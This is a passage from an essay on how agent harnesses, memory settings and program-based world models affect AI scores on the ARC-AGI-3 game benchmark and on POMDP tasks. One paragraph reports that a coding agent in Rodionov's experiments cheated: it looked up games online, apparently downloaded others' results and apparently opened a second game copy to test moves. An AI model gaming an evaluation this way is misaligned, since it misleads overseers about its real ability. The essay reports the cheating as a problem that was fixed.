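| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. On average it needed about half as many.

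### What the model carries forward

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long (compaction). These models therefore store their memory mostly as text, unlike the recurrent networks in the T-mazes.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost without those two settings. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 frames.

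OpenAI changed both settings and ran Sol on the 25 public games. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also spent less time reasoning before each move, because it no longer had to work out the game again every turn.

Astra's results fit the same explanation. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", but only 62.7% in the standard setup at the highest effort. Effort also mattered much more in the standard setup, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, compared with 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Extra reasoning would help more in the standard setup if the model had to reconstruct its understanding at every turn there.

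But these comparisons don't prove that memory was the bottleneck. The adapter changes two things at once, and because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, removing that reasoning puts a model in an unfamiliar situation as well as taking away information.

The standard setup also provides a memory, so Astra could have written down every rule it found. It may have had trouble deciding what was worth writing down, which would make the gap partly a problem of state discovery. Squaring also exaggerates the difference between the setups. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than people would score about 63%, close to Astra's standard result.

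Memory doesn't explain the difference between models either. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with its reasoning preserved, while Astra scored 62.7% on the harder semi-private games without preserved reasoning. A more informative experiment would give a model in the standard setup a correct description of the rules and the current state at every turn. If its score rose to nearly 100%, the problem would be finding and retaining the right description, rather than planning with it.

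A setup can also contain part of the solution. The Foundation hired researchers to build setups using three public games, then tested the setups on the rest. With one setup, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one new game but stayed at 0% on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark's co-creator François Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but rules out setups made for the benchmark. Scores from such setups would partly measure people's work rather than the model's.

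### Astra's shorthand

Astra's notes give some idea of the states it found. In one game, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms and rotates them. Astra recorded its situation as "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…", which gives the level, how far the hub has turned and the length of the mechanism with colour 14. It also listed the screen position of each control, such as "rotate=(49,18)", and wrote plans like "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1".

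A frame of 4,096 cells in 16 colours takes 16,384 bits to write down. Astra's note reduces it to a handful of numbers that the player can change, much as the lead in the tiger problem replaces a long sequence of sounds. In another game, a note gave the player's position and direction, whether it was carrying anything, and the turn number, which a single frame may not show.

Nobody told Astra to use this notation. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and compact. Each published note describes a single current state or plan. We can't tell from these whether Astra considered alternatives in its private reasoning, or how much its choices depended on the notes.

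Astra could also write and run code in a more advanced setup called PRO-LONG. In a maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and for the patrols' movements. Another program compared predictions with what happened.

### Writing the world model as a program

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, makes this way of playing the whole method. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs, writes a simulation of the game in Python. It starts from nearly empty templates and works in a loop:

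1. It writes code that converts a frame into a state, predicts how each action changes the state, and draws the resulting frame.
2. A verifier runs this code on all the recorded actions and checks whether it reproduces every past observation.
3. The agent simplifies the code and runs the verifier again.
4. It searches for a winning sequence of actions inside the simulation.
5. A separate program carries out the plan in the real game. After each move, it compares the predicted frame with the actual one and stops at the first difference. The agent then has to correct its model before continuing.

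The third step is needed because many programs can reproduce the same history. A first version might contain a separate line for every wall the agent has bumped into. A shorter one could block movement into every cell of the walls' colour, which also covers walls the agent hasn't touched yet. Hutter's code length also favours this kind of simplicity, but Rodionov doesn't calculate a score. Instead, the controller repeatedly prompts the agent to replace special cases with general rules.

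The fifth step limits how many moves a mistake wastes. If a plan has 30 moves and the model is wrong about the fourth, the agent loses four moves instead of 30 and can identify exactly which prediction to fix.

Rodionov tested the method once on each of the 25 public games:

| Language model | Games completed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 41.29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 58.12% |

In the official setup, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, but that was on the harder semi-private games. Results on individual games varied a lot. On one game, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.80%. On another, where GPT-5.4 had completed four levels, GPT-5.5 took 1,586 actions on the first level without solving it. Seven of the GPT-5.5 runs ended early because of service failures or usage limits, and Rodionov counted the scores they had reached by then.

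Rodionov also had to stop the agent from cheating. In earlier versions, it could find the real name of a game and look it up online, and one run apparently downloaded a record of someone else's results. Another run seems to have opened a second copy of the game to try moves that wouldn't count. He blocked these methods and discarded the old scores.

The agent keeps only one model at a time. Rodionov thinks it sometimes commits too early to a wrong one and keeps repairing it instead of looking for an alternative, as Opus 4.7 did. He suggests having several agents build models independently while only one acts in the game. He hasn't tested this or measured how much each part of the loop contributes. Preliminary experiments suggested that simpler versions might do about as well, but those experiments used the setup that allowed cheating.

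*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a related system that is a useful comparison with memory alone. Schema also has a model write the game as a program, test that program and plan inside it. The paper separates "state grounding", which finds the objects and variables, from "mechanism discovery", which finds how actions change them.

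On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official setup, 38.3% with its reasoning preserved and 95.35% with Schema. Lack of memory therefore explains only part of Sol's low official score. The Schema score is slightly inflated because Schema reran every game that scored below 80% and kept the better result, but a second attempt could hardly explain most of the 57-point difference.

Small models can also use code this way. ARC Prize awarded its first milestone prize for the benchmark to Tufa Labs, whose small open model plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs later won the 2026 contest with a score of 72.56%.

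### Programs for a world the agent can't see

Rodionov's verifier can require an exact match because the games have no randomness and most of the relevant state is visible. In a POMDP, even a correct model may fail to predict an observation because the agent doesn't know the current state. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to POMDPs with a program called Pinductor.

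Pinductor starts with ten recorded episodes, a written description of the task and a list of the variables that make up a state, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. It is not given the values of these variables in the recorded episodes. A language model writes four pieces of code that specify how episodes begin, how actions change the state, what the agent observes and what reward it gets.

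To score a candidate, Pinductor runs a particle filter with the candidate's own code and compares the observation that each particle predicts with the recorded one. A particle's weight is proportional to

$$e^{-d/\kappa}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two observations and $\kappa$ sets how forgiving the comparison is. In the grid tasks with $\kappa = 1$, a particle that predicts 90% of the visible cells correctly gets a weight of about 0.73, and one that predicts half of them gets about 0.13. Getting the agent's direction wrong multiplies the weight by another 0.37. The candidate's score is high if its likely particles predict the recorded observations well at every step. A partly correct program therefore scores better than a hopeless one, which gives the search something to improve.

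Pinductor keeps every candidate in a tree. In each round, it picks one to revise, favouring high scores but also leaving some chance for candidates it has rarely picked. The language model receives the candidate's code, its score and its worst errors, along with the situations in which the candidates' predictions of what happens next differ most, since at least some of them must be wrong there. It then writes several new versions. At the end, Pinductor plans with a candidate picked at random from those whose scores are close to the best.

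So Pinductor runs two searches in parallel. The tree holds many possible models of the world, and each model has many particles, each representing a possible present state.

Keeping several candidates is useful because language models are inconsistent. When Six and colleagues sent the same request 50 times for a block-stacking task, 36% of the replies contained a completely correct model. At that rate, five independent replies have an 89% chance of including at least one correct model, though the program still needs a score to distinguish it from the others.

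### How well Pinductor's models work

Six and colleagues compared Pinductor with POMDP Coder, a similar method that receives the true hidden states after each episode. The two performed about equally well on five tasks in small grid worlds. Pinductor's belief also concentrated on the true state over an episode, although it had no access to that state in training.

Revising the candidates greatly improved the results. In a room with lava, the full method won 83% of episodes, compared with 8% for a single request to the language model. In a set of four rooms, it won 80%, compared with 5%. On most tasks, Pinductor did about as well after three episodes of its own as DreamerV3, a leading method that learns a world model with a neural network, did after a thousand. Both started with the same ten recordings.

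The other two kinds of task show different limits:

| Task and method | Episodes won | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy MineSweeper, Pinductor | 67% | 0.68 |
| Easy MineSweeper, POMDP Coder | 67% | 0.72 |
| Block stacking, Pinductor | 60% | 0.16 |
| Block stacking, POMDP Coder | 100% | 0.35 |
| Block stacking, correct model with Pinductor's filter and planner | 97% | 0.26 |

In the block-stacking task, the agent sees only the stack in front of it and the block it holds. Six and colleagues traced Pinductor's errors to one rule, which determines what the gripper does at the end of the row. The ten recordings fit more than one version of this rule, so no score computed from them could identify the right one. The agent needed to run a suitable experiment to tell the versions apart, and its own episodes didn't reliably correct the mistake.

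The medium and hard versions of MineSweeper are evidence against the claim that ordinary methods suffice once the states are known. To win, the agent has to make 30 or 54 safe clicks in a row. Pinductor failed, and its filter and planner still failed when Six and colleagues gave them the correct model. The remaining difficulty was estimating where the mines were and planning, rather than discovering the rules.

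### Do the games and the training make discovery too easy?

ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals, unlike the real world. Determinism makes discovery much easier, because a single wrong prediction proves that the model is wrong. In the tiger problem, a correct model would fail to predict the sound 15% of the time, so stopping at every mismatch would make no sense. Pinductor's graded score can handle such noise, but its tests also used small symbolic worlds. It did poorly in preliminary experiments on balancing a pole, where the observations are continuous numbers. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) finds Astra's symbolic models impressive but calls their robustness the key question, and expects many problems in open-ended tasks.

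Another objection is that the models may already have the right distinctions from pretraining and only need to select the ones that fit, rather than discover them. Six and colleagues' results support this for Pinductor. It does worse with a weaker language model or with less descriptive information about the task, and they say that ten recordings alone wouldn't be enough to identify the full model. People also supplied the list of state variables and the measure of distance between observations, so Pinductor only had to find the rules.

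The evidence is less direct for ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation suspects that developers' training data covered its two earlier benchmarks densely. In one test, Gemini 3 matched number codes to the correct colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the codes or the benchmark. The designers therefore kept most of the new games private and made these private games different from the public ones and from existing video games. A model is thus unlikely to have memorised the solutions, but it may still have learned from thousands of other games that keys move things, walls block them and matching shapes often matter.

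Such knowledge doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout when the task was to combine keys, and wasted actions testing that idea. A player who knows many possible distinctions must still find out which ones apply, and early models with broad knowledge of games scored below 1%. People also bring ideas about objects, space and goals to these games, and the designers chose the games to rely on exactly those ideas. A stricter test of discovery would need rules that don't match any of them, and people might find such games very hard too.
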